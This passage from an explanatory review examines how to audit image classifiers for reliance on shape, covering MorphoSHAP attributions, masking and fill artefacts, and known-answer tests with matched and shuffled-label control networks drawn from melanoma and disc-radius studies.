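An auditor can also use the formula without the search to generate outlines for a two-way design, since *c*₁ and *c*₋₁ set the basic elongation and the higher coefficients control how ragged the edge is. The auditor needs to rescale the area after each change, and to recompute the descriptors because strong detail can alter the measured elongation.

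### MorphoSHAP: naming the regions that matter

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses shape descriptors to explain individual decisions. It divides an image into regions, names each region's shape and estimates how much it contributed to the score.

The program finds the regions with an established technique called the Tree of Shapes. For each brightness level, it collects the connected patches that are darker than that level and those that are at least that bright, then fills any holes in them. Any two of these regions are either separate or nested, like a pupil inside an eye. The program then discards any region that overlaps by more than half with those it has already kept.

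The remaining regions receive a size class, from under 1% of the image to at least half of it, and a name. The rules apply in this order, and the first that fits decides the name:

| Test | Name |
|---|---|
| Elongation above 2.5 | Elongated |
| Circularity above 0.82 | Circle |
| Simplified outline has 3 corners | Triangle |
| Simplified outline has 4 corners | Rectangle |
| Simplified outline has 5 or 6 corners | Polygon |
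| None of these | Complex |

Elongation here is the ratio of the sides of the smallest rectangle, at any angle, that encloses the region. The shape names are loose. A smooth 2:1 ellipse has a circularity of 0.84 and a regular pentagon has 0.86, so both count as circles.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also trained a small network to name regions from 24 measurements. It named shapes more accurately than the rules did, but both did much worse on regions extracted from a larger image:

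| Test | Rules | Trained namer |
|---|---|---|
| Single artificial shapes | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| Shapes extracted from artificial scenes | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Real traffic signs | 57.0% | 74.4% |

#### Sharing out the score

Each region's contribution is its Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the participants. In an invented example, an image has two separate regions, A and B, and the network's score is 1 with both hidden, 4 with only A visible, 2 with only B visible and 6 with both visible. Revealing A adds 3 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes after B, so A's Shapley value is the average, 3.5. Revealing B adds 1 point if it comes first and 2 if it comes after A, so its value is 1.5. The two values add up to 5, the full rise in score from 1 to 6.

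With many regions there are too many combinations to try, so the program samples 1,024 of them and fits a weighted sum to the scores. It hides a region by painting its pixels mid-grey. The output is a list of entries such as "large elongated structure, +0.41". The program can also turn this list into a sentence or total it over all the images of a class.

#### What the benchmarks measure

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared their method with ten others on three networks and five image collections. The insertion test reveals regions in order of importance and averages the predicted class's score as it does so, so a higher average is better. The deletion test hides regions in the same order, so a lower average is better. The "best rival" may be a different method in each cell.

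| Collection | Insertion: MorphoSHAP | Insertion: best rival | Deletion: MorphoSHAP | Deletion: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.126 | 0.144 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| Waterbirds (birds on altered backgrounds) | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| TissueMNIST (tissue) | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.144 | 0.139 |

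The comparison partly reflects the size of the units each method adds or removes, which are regions for MorphoSHAP and small patches or pixels for some of the others. If the top-ranked region covers 60% of the image, a single step reveals 60% of the pixels and the score can recover almost at once. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of revealed pixels would be fairer.

In one study, 43 volunteers chose MorphoSHAP's picture as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials. This is evidence that the pictures are easy to use, but not that the shape names correctly describe what the network relies on.

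#### Is the named shape the evidence?

Prabhakaran and colleagues present their method as a way to learn what type of visual structure a network relies on. They describe the totals for whole classes as "revealing the underlying geometric priors learned by the neural network". They acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction depends mainly on fine texture, and suggest also using texture to divide images.

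Hiding a region removes its texture and colour along with its shape, which is a more basic problem than lower performance on textured images. Suppose an image contains one long, grainy cell. A network that relies on grain and one that relies on outline could both lose 5 points when the program hides the cell. MorphoSHAP would report "elongated structure, +5" for both. This label correctly describes the region that mattered, but it doesn't show that elongation was the reason.

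The grey paint could even mislead in the opposite direction. If the background stays visible, the hidden cell becomes a grey patch with the same exact outline. A network that relies on outline might then keep its score, so the cell would get little credit, but one that relies on grain would lose its evidence, and the "elongated" cell would get a lot.

The regions may also be texture. Because the Tree of Shapes builds regions from brightness, speckles inside a cell can become separate regions, and the rules would classify round ones as "small circles". A network that responded to speckle would then appear to rely on small circular structures.

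Another problem with the class totals is that the paper's text doesn't match its table. According to the text, rectangles were the leading shape for 46.2% of street signs, but the table gives 10.0%. The text describes spiral galaxies in terms of rectangular cores and complex arms, but in the table circles are the leading shape for 66% of barred spirals and 70% of tightly wound unbarred ones. These figures are too inconsistent to support a claim about what any of the networks learned.

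MorphoSHAP would be more useful for choosing where to run a shape test. Once it has identified an important region, the auditor could replace the region's texture while keeping its outline, then change the outline while keeping the original texture. Only the second edit tests whether the named shape matters.

### When the test images look unnatural

A network may respond to edited images in ways it never responds to ordinary ones. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that masking a small part of a photograph, anywhere in the image, can make a convolutional network misclassify it. The network seems to respond to the pattern of the mask instead of what remains visible.

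The outline of a patch can matter as much as what the patch covers. In the Fourier-shape study, researchers placed plain white patches on people in photographs and ran a person detector on the images. Simple patches, such as rectangles and stars, left the detector's confidence between 93.2% and 94.9%. A patch of similar area with an optimised outline lowered it to 15.9%. An auditor who used that patch to hide part of a person might conclude that the hidden part was essential to the detection.

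Painting over a region of an image removes the content, introduces a new colour and adds the shape of the mask. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) separates these three effects and proposes layer masking, which also applies the mask inside the network so that the network processes only the visible part. Layer masking depended least on the mask's shape among the methods compared.

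Mask shape also affects benchmark scores. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape alone can reveal the class. For example, if the object tends to be on the left in one class and on the right in another, a classifier retrained on the masked images can learn to predict the class from the position of the blank area.

#### Choosing a fill

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores also vary widely with the fill, and that the fills that remove the most information make an image least like the training images. The insertion test starts from such an unnatural image, so it favours methods that restore a familiar-looking image in few steps, such as those that reveal large regions.

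MorphoSHAP's results show the same sensitivity. On photographs and satellite images, its deletion score was 0.186 with a white fill, 0.244 with grey and 0.337 with black. Prabhakaran and colleagues call the method robust across fills, but attribute the poor result with black to the fill making satellite images look unnatural. In the main comparison, some weaker methods scored closer to 0.337 than MorphoSHAP did.

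*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, to replace the hidden region with something plausible. For cells, it would matter that the generator handles some narrowly defined categories poorly and often adds a whole new object when it has to fill more than half of an image.

A generator can also restore what the auditor meant to remove. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the mask over three rose hips in a photograph left a few of their pixels uncovered at the border, and the generator used these to paint the rose hips back in. Enlarging the mask by a few pixels hides such remnants, but in a cell image it would also remove some of the background next to the cell's edge.

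Another approach is to train the network on edited images so that the edits are familiar at test time. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does this by deleting square patches from the training images. The patches follow a fixed grid, so their position cannot reveal the class. The paper also shows that deleting regions that follow the objects' outlines could leak information, an objection that applies to MorphoSHAP's regions. The drawback for an audit is that the retrained network may rely on different properties from the one already in use.

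#### Comparing complete images

The two-way design avoids blank areas because all four of its images contain a whole cell. Lei You's method shows why this helps. It takes two complete images that differ in one property, reveals both gradually and records the difference in the network's scores at each stage. A difference that appears only in the partly revealed images is classed as fragility instead of evidence. In tests on photographs with altered backgrounds, changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. Fragility more than quadrupled, while the evidence barely changed.

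Even a complete image can be unlike those in the collection. If the cells in a collection range in elongation from 1 to 1.6, a cell with an elongation of 3 is far outside that range, however well the auditor draws it. The auditor should therefore stretch cells in small steps, stay mostly within the natural range, and treat a response that begins only beyond it as weak evidence that the network relies on shape.

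Editing may leave traces, such as a faint seam at the new edge. To measure their effect, the auditor can run a sham edit, which cuts out the cell and rebuilds it with its original outline and texture. In an invented example, the sham edit lowers the score by 0.15 and stretching the cell to 1.5:1 lowers it by 0.20. Most of the second drop then comes from the editing, and only the remaining 0.05 could be evidence that the network relies on the outline.

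## How can the audit itself be checked?

An auditor can test the method on networks when they already know what those networks rely on. For example, if a regression attributes part of a network's score to elongation, the auditor can run the same regression on a network trained to respond only to texture. If it attributes part of that network's score to elongation too, the first result is weak evidence that the original network relies on elongation.

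This known-answer test needs two kinds of control network. A positive control has learned to detect one chosen property, which the audit should find. A negative control is trained on shuffled labels, which are unrelated to the images, so the audit should find nothing. The mixed-label networks in the limpet study were negative controls for the classification, but nobody ran the descriptor comparison on them.

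### Planting the answer

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in dog photographs and X-rays. Each signal appeared in only one class of the training images. To test whether a network relied on a signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the network switched its answer to the signal's class. They called a network reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

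When the researchers knew which signal to look for, saliency maps and concept vectors could reveal the tag and the stripes, but did worse with the blur. Saliency maps also sometimes highlighted a signal in networks that did not rely on it. In a separate experiment with 200 people, none of the methods helped those who had not been told about possible signals. A descriptor audit has the same limitation, because it can only detect reliance on properties that the auditor thought to measure.

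*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tests concept vectors on computer-generated pictures whose class definitions determine which features should matter. Each picture contains several objects, each with its own shape, colour and texture, and one class consists of pictures with a striped triangle. When all combinations of shape, colour and texture were equally common, concept vectors correctly showed stripes and triangles as important for that class. When only triangles were red, concept vectors also showed red as important, although the network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle.

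Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red, and that the method credited it because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions. The network's perfect accuracy does not quite prove this, because every red object in that collection was a triangle, and a network could have used red as supporting evidence without making mistakes. Recolouring the triangles and recording whether the network's scores change would show whether it used red.

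Randomising everything except the intended clue gives a firmer answer. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses artificial birds in ten classes. Each class has one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a particular form, and the other parts vary at random. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds drawn from the same source for every class, so the background cannot reveal the class. This design tests whether a saliency map points to the right place, but not whether an audit can tell an object's outline from its surface.

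### A test on melanoma networks

Rahman and colleagues tested audits of melanoma networks on properties that doctors look for. Their seven properties, which they call concepts, come from a checklist for examining moles under magnification:

- pigment network, a mesh of brown lines
- blue-whitish veil
- vascular structures, or visible blood vessels
- pigmentation
- streaks
- dots and globules
- regression structures, or faded areas where the lesion has partly disappeared (called "faded areas" here, to avoid confusion with statistical regression).

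These are colours and skin structures, not measurements of an outline. The study is useful for shape audits because of its design.

Rahman and colleagues trained an image generator with seven settings, one for each concept. Dermatologists had not labelled the training images for these concepts, so another network, the first labeller, supplied the values. Each picture starts from random noise. They kept the noise and six settings fixed and raised the seventh from 0 to 1, which produced a series of similar lesions with, for example, increasing pigmentation. They recorded how much a melanoma network's unbounded score changed over the series.

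They did this from four starting points, two with concept values from real benign moles and real melanomas and two with more extreme composite values.

The settings did not isolate the concepts. Rahman and colleagues checked the pictures with a second labeller, a network trained separately on experts' labels. Only four of the seven settings raised their own concept more than any other setting did: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and faded areas. Even these settings changed other concepts. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the second labeller's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but its reading for veil by 7.2. A network that responds to this setting may therefore be responding to something that looks like a veil.

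#### Controls that taught the wrong thing

The researchers wrote the pass conditions into their code before the first audit. For a positive control, the setting for its target had to produce the largest positive and statistically significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. For a negative control, the largest effect of any setting had to stay below a quarter of the typical value for the melanoma networks.

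The first positive controls were networks trained to separate the quarter of the images with the highest values for one concept from the quarter with the lowest. The pigmentation control passed, but the veil control failed from all four starting points, so the audit was invalid under its own rule.

The control was at least partly at fault. The first labeller gave only 41 of 33,126 images a veil value of 0.5 or more, so the top and bottom quarters differed little in veil but a lot in two other concepts. The audit found that the vascular and pigmentation settings each raised this control's score by 4.9, while the veil setting raised it by only 1.2. This is a reasonable result for a network trained on those groups. The generator may also be at fault, because its veil setting was one of the three that did not mainly change their own concept.

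Concept vectors passed the same veil control, but Rahman and colleagues explain that the result was circular because the vector's example images and the control's training groups came from the same faulty labels. A method can therefore fail a badly made control even if it describes the network correctly, or pass because it shares the control's errors.

#### Pairing the images

The researchers then built matched controls for the four concepts with usable settings. For each image with a high value of the target concept, they looked for an unused image with a low value that had the same diagnosis and was as close as possible on the other six concepts. They discarded pairs that were too far apart.

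| Difference between the two training groups | Veil, top and bottom quarters | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept | 0.33 standard deviations | 2.14 to 4.17 |
| Most different other concept | 1.22 | 0.158 or less |

Each concept had four controls, three of one convolutional design and one transformer. All 16 passed.

These controls still depended on the first labeller, which had also supplied the generator's settings. If it mistook dark skin for pigmentation, for example, the control and the setting could agree without either involving pigmentation. The researchers therefore repeated the test with pairs chosen by the second labeller. All 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation passed. Faded areas had only 37 training pairs, below the researchers' preset minimum of 50, so they did not count that concept as confirmed.

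The 28 passes are not independent, because the four controls for each concept share the same training pairs. The two labellers also learned from the same expert-labelled images and may share some errors. Rahman and colleagues wrote the rules for the matched controls after the first test had failed, but before they knew how the new controls would perform.

Concept vectors recovered the target in 11 of the 16 controls built with the first labeller, failing on all four transformers and on one convolutional network taught pigmentation. Part of the reason is that one of the two layers tested in each convolutional network was its last. Only averaging and a weighted sum follow that layer, so the gradient of the unbounded score is the same for every image. The method measures the share of images for which the score rises along the vector, and at that layer this share can only be 0 or 1. The bidirectional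 relevance score would also be undefined there, because it divides by the standard deviation of the sensitivities, which would be zero.

### Why shuffled labels do not make a blank network

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard training can fit completely random labels perfectly, with the network memorising the images. Such a network has learned nothing about the intended classes, but it still responds to images.

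*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) explains part of this response. Maennel and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on random labels still aligns the first layer's filters with the main patterns of variation in the images, and they observed this alignment in networks trained on small photographs. Rahman and colleagues' shuffled-label networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which gave them another source of structure.

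The first shuffled-label network in the melanoma study passed as a negative control only before the researchers adjusted for how much each network's scores varied. Its largest response to any setting was 0.091, compared with a typical 3.99 for the melanoma networks, giving a ratio of 0.023, well under the limit of 0.25. But the standard deviation of its scores on real images was only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma networks. When the researchers divided each network's effects by the standard deviation of its own scores, the ratio rose to 0.47, which would have failed.

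They then trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels. Across all 18, the significance test marked 13% of the combinations of setting and starting point as positive effects. A test with a 5% error rate, split between positive and negative effects, should mark about 2.5% at most. The test counts each generated series as separate evidence, so it only checks whether one network responds consistently, and a network can respond consistently to darker pictures without having learned anything about melanoma.

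The rule for positive controls was also too lenient. It would have accepted 4 of the 18 shuffled-label networks as pigmentation detectors and 1 as a pigment-network detector. Rahman and colleagues therefore calculated a standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target − largest effect of any other concept) ÷ standard deviation of the network's scores

If a control's score rises by 6 for its target and by 2 for the next concept, and its scores have a standard deviation of 4, the margin is (6 − 2)/4 = 1. If a weakly responding network's score rises by 0.06 and 0.02, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, its target also ranks first, but the margin is only (0.06 − 0.02)/0.4 = 0.1.

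The margin separated every matched control for pigment network and vascular structures, and 7 of the 8 for pigmentation, from all 18 shuffled-label networks. The controls for faded areas had margins close to zero, so their earlier passes were weak evidence. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, so a new study would have to confirm it.

The shuffled-label networks also provide a baseline for the real ones. Changing the pigmentation setting moved the scores of the six main melanoma networks by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. The average for the shuffled-label networks was 0.23, and 95% of those networks were below 0.88. The melanoma networks' average response is therefore about four times the shuffled-label average, but not far above the shuffled-label networks' 95th percentile.

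### A regression that passed

Rahman and colleagues fitted each network's score on 969 real test images as a weighted sum of the second labeller's seven concept readings and the image's average colour. This regression is the closest thing in the study to a descriptor audit. Replacing the concept readings with circularity, elongation and solidity would turn it into the surrogate model of a shape audit.

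The regression did very well on the controls. The last column of the table gives the average rank correlation between results for networks of the same design trained from different random starts.

| Method | Controls matched by first labeller | Controls matched by second labeller | Agreement between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 |
| Concept vectors | 11 of 16 | Not tested | 0.32 |
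| Regression on concept readings | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.98 |

The 12 passes with the second labeller are circular, because its readings both defined the controls' labels and served as the regression's inputs. The 16 passes with the first labeller are better evidence.

On the real melanoma networks, however, the regression and the generator produced different results. Both columns below cover the same six networks but use different units, so only the signs and the order of the concepts are comparable.

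| Concept | Regression coefficient | Average change in score as the generator's setting rises |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular structures | +0.66 to +0.99, the largest in all six | +0.29 |
| Pigmentation | Smaller than for vascular structures | +2.77 |
| Faded areas | −0.51 to −0.07 | +2.17 |

A stable result can therefore still be wrong, because a regression can produce the same error every time if the same concepts overlap in the same images.

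#### What matching hides

Rahman and colleagues explain that matching removes most of the correlation between the target and the other measured concepts, so a control gains little from learning anything except its target. Association and intervention then give nearly the same results. The melanoma networks learned from ordinary images, in which the concepts occur together, and probably use several of them.

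The matching changed the controls' training images, but the regression used the same 969 ordinary images for every network. It could therefore still have attributed some of the controls' behavior to the wrong concepts. The pass mark would not have revealed this, because it required only that the target have the largest coefficient.

The earlier example of elongation and texture shows how this can happen. The correlation (0.8) and the error variance of the texture measurement (0.25) are the same as before. The table gives the regression coefficients for two networks, on ordinary images and on images in which elongation and texture are unrelated.

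| Network's score | Images used in the regression | Elongation | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only | Ordinary | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Texture only | Properties unrelated | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 × texture + 0.3 × elongation | Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 × texture + 0.3 × elongation | Properties unrelated | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The network that uses only texture is like a matched control. On ordinary images, the regression wrongly credits elongation but still ranks texture first, so it passes. For the network that uses both properties, the same error makes the regression rank elongation first, although texture matters more than twice as much. A regression can therefore pass every single-target control and still misrank the properties in a real network.

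#### The generator was not right either

The melanoma networks did respond to vascular structures, as the regression had indicated, but side effects of the generator's vascular setting hid part of the response. Rahman and colleagues found this when they investigated why the setting had so little effect. They related the change in score for each generated picture to the changes in all seven concept readings and in colour. The increase in vascular structures raised the melanoma scores by between 0.40 and 1.25, but the setting also lowered the readings for other concepts, which reduced the scores by between 0.12 and 0.77.

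This analysis recovered the target in 14 of the 16 controls matched by the first labeller, which is some reason to trust it. The two misses were controls for faded areas, where the regression and the generator still give opposite signs. The measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the melanoma networks' responses, so much of what moved the scores remains unidentified.

### A known target with an unexpected mechanism

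Rahman and colleagues note that knowing a control's training target does not reveal its mechanism, because the control may use anything that accompanies the target. An experiment with discs shows that the mechanism can differ greatly from the target, even in a tiny network.

Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023), in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, trained a convolutional network to estimate the radius of a disc at the centre of a 32 × 32 image. The network had a single filter, followed by a step that sets negative values to zero and then one weighted sum. If the disc was always brighter than the background, the typical error was 0.7 pixels. If it could be brighter or darker, the error was 2.6 pixels, and the network often output roughly the average radius.

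The researchers could not tell how the network worked by looking at its weights. They solved a simpler version by hand, in which the image is a single row of pixels with a bright stretch in the middle:

1. The filter subtracts neighbouring brightness values. This gives a positive peak at the left end of the stretch, a negative peak at the right end and zero elsewhere.
2. The network adds a small constant, say 0.1, so that the flat parts become 0.1.
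3. The next step sets negative values to zero. The right end becomes a gap of depth 0.1, however strong the contrast is.
4. The final weights are zero in the left half, which removes the positive peak, whose height does depend on the contrast. In the right half, the weights fall steadily with distance from the centre. A gap farther out therefore takes less from the total, and the total rises with the radius.

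If the stretch is darker than the background, the peak and the gap swap places. The gap then falls where the weights are zero, and the total depends on contrast. Dagès and colleagues show that a second convolutional layer can solve this.

The weights learned from rows of pixels closely resembled this design. On images, the successful network did something similar along one fixed direction and combined the results over about a quarter of the disc's edge. It had learned neither the area nor the widest distance across the disc.

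Measuring discs could not reveal this, because all the usual ways of calculating a radius give the same result for a disc. For other shapes the results differ. A 3:1 ellipse with the same area as a disc of radius 20 has a radius of 20 if calculated from the area, 24.6 from the perimeter and 34.6 from half the greatest width. If a network uses the edge near one direction, its answer should vary between roughly 11.5 and 34.6 as the ellipse turns. Dagès and colleagues did not test ellipses, but their account of the mechanism implies this result.

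A control network trained to separate long cells from round ones could use the sharp curvature of the tips instead of elongation. An audit that credited curvature would then be correct but would fail a test that expects elongation. The auditor should therefore check which features the controls use before judging the audit against them.

### A version for outline descriptors

No published study appears to have run a known-answer test on an audit based on outline descriptors. Imoto and colleagues knew the proportions of the shapes they drew, but they did not know beforehand what their network relied on. Prabhakaran and colleagues evaluated MorphoSHAP with benchmarks and a volunteer study, but none of these had a known answer about shape.

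The melanoma design would transfer to cells with four kinds of control, all with the same architecture and training procedure as the network under audit:

| Control | What it learns from | What the audit should report |
|---|---|---|
| Elongation | Long and round cells, paired for grain, brightness and size | Elongation first |
| Texture | Grainy and smooth cells, paired for elongation, brightness and size | No more elongation than in the shuffled-label networks |
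| Mixture | Cells in which the two properties are unrelated, each labelled with the number 0.7 × grain + 0.3 × elongation | Both properties, with texture first |
| Shuffled labels | The ordinary collection, with its labels reassigned at random | No consistent preference |

The texture control matters most because it shows how much of elongation's coefficient comes from its correlation with grain. Shuffled-label networks show only how large a coefficient can be when a network has learned nothing relevant. The mixture is included because single-target controls are too easy for a regression.

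In the elongation control, smooth long cells and smooth round cells also differ in circularity, so the auditor should count credit for either elongation or circularity as a pass.

#### Making the controls

The auditor measures elongation and grain for every cell and pairs the cells as Rahman and colleagues did, then repeats the measurements with a second segmentation program and a different texture descriptor. The pairs in Rahman and colleagues' study looked balanced according to the labeller used to choose them, but differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in other concepts according to the other labeller. Segmentation masks that follow texture would cause the same problem for cells.

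Pairing also leaves less data to train on. The second labeller's three successful sets contained only 109 to 190 pairs, from 4,518 training images. If a collection has almost no round, grainy cells, there may be too few pairs to train on, in which case the auditor will have to edit or draw cells.

The auditor can verify each control by adapting Adebayo and colleagues' check. For the elongation networks, this means stretching round cells without changing their grain and counting how often the answer switches to "long". Adding grain to round cells should rarely cause this switch. Comparing ellipses with round-ended rods of the same elongation would show whether the network uses the tips.

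Controls trained on drawn shapes need this check too. *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016) describes networks that learned to tell horizontal from vertical shapes. When the researchers filled new shapes with a texture running at right angles to the outline, the networks' accuracy ranged from perfect to no better than guessing, and nothing during training predicted which networks would do well. An auditor should therefore train several copies of each control, check which property each copy relies on, and discard those that rely on the wrong one before looking at the audit's results.

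#### Setting the pass marks

The audit should run on the ordinary collection, where elongation and grain occur together, because that is where it will be used on the real network. Running it only on balanced cells would hide the false credit for elongation. Before the run, the auditor could publish these conditions:

- In at least three of four elongation networks, the coefficient of elongation is larger than in every shuffled-label network.
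- In at least three of four texture networks, it is no larger than the largest value among the shuffled-label networks.
- In at least three of four mixture networks, texture ranks above elongation.

Auditors should divide all coefficients by the standard deviation of the network's scores, so that a network with a narrow range of scores does not look unresponsive. With *R* shuffled-label networks, the smallest probability that the comparison can give is 1 ÷ (*R* + 1), which occurs when a result exceeds all of them. For Rahman and colleagues' 18 networks, this minimum is 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Nineteen networks would be enough to reach that threshold, and 99 would be enough to reach 0.01.

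Suppose the largest elongation coefficient among 19 shuffled-label networks is 0.20, and the coefficients range from 0.62 to 0.81 in the four elongation networks and from 0.28 to 0.35 in the four texture networks. These numbers are invented, but the texture values are close to the 0.33 calculated earlier. Both groups exceed 0.20, so the audit passes the first condition and fails the second. It can detect reliance on elongation, but it also reports that reliance in the texture networks, which don't have it.

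If the real network then has a coefficient of 0.40, that is well above the coefficients of the shuffled-label networks but only slightly above those of networks that ignore elongation, so the auditor should not conclude that the real network relies on shape. Better texture measurements might lower the coefficients of the networks that ignore elongation, and the auditor could then repeat the test with new controls and the same pass marks. Otherwise, the remaining option is to edit the cells and test the real network directly.
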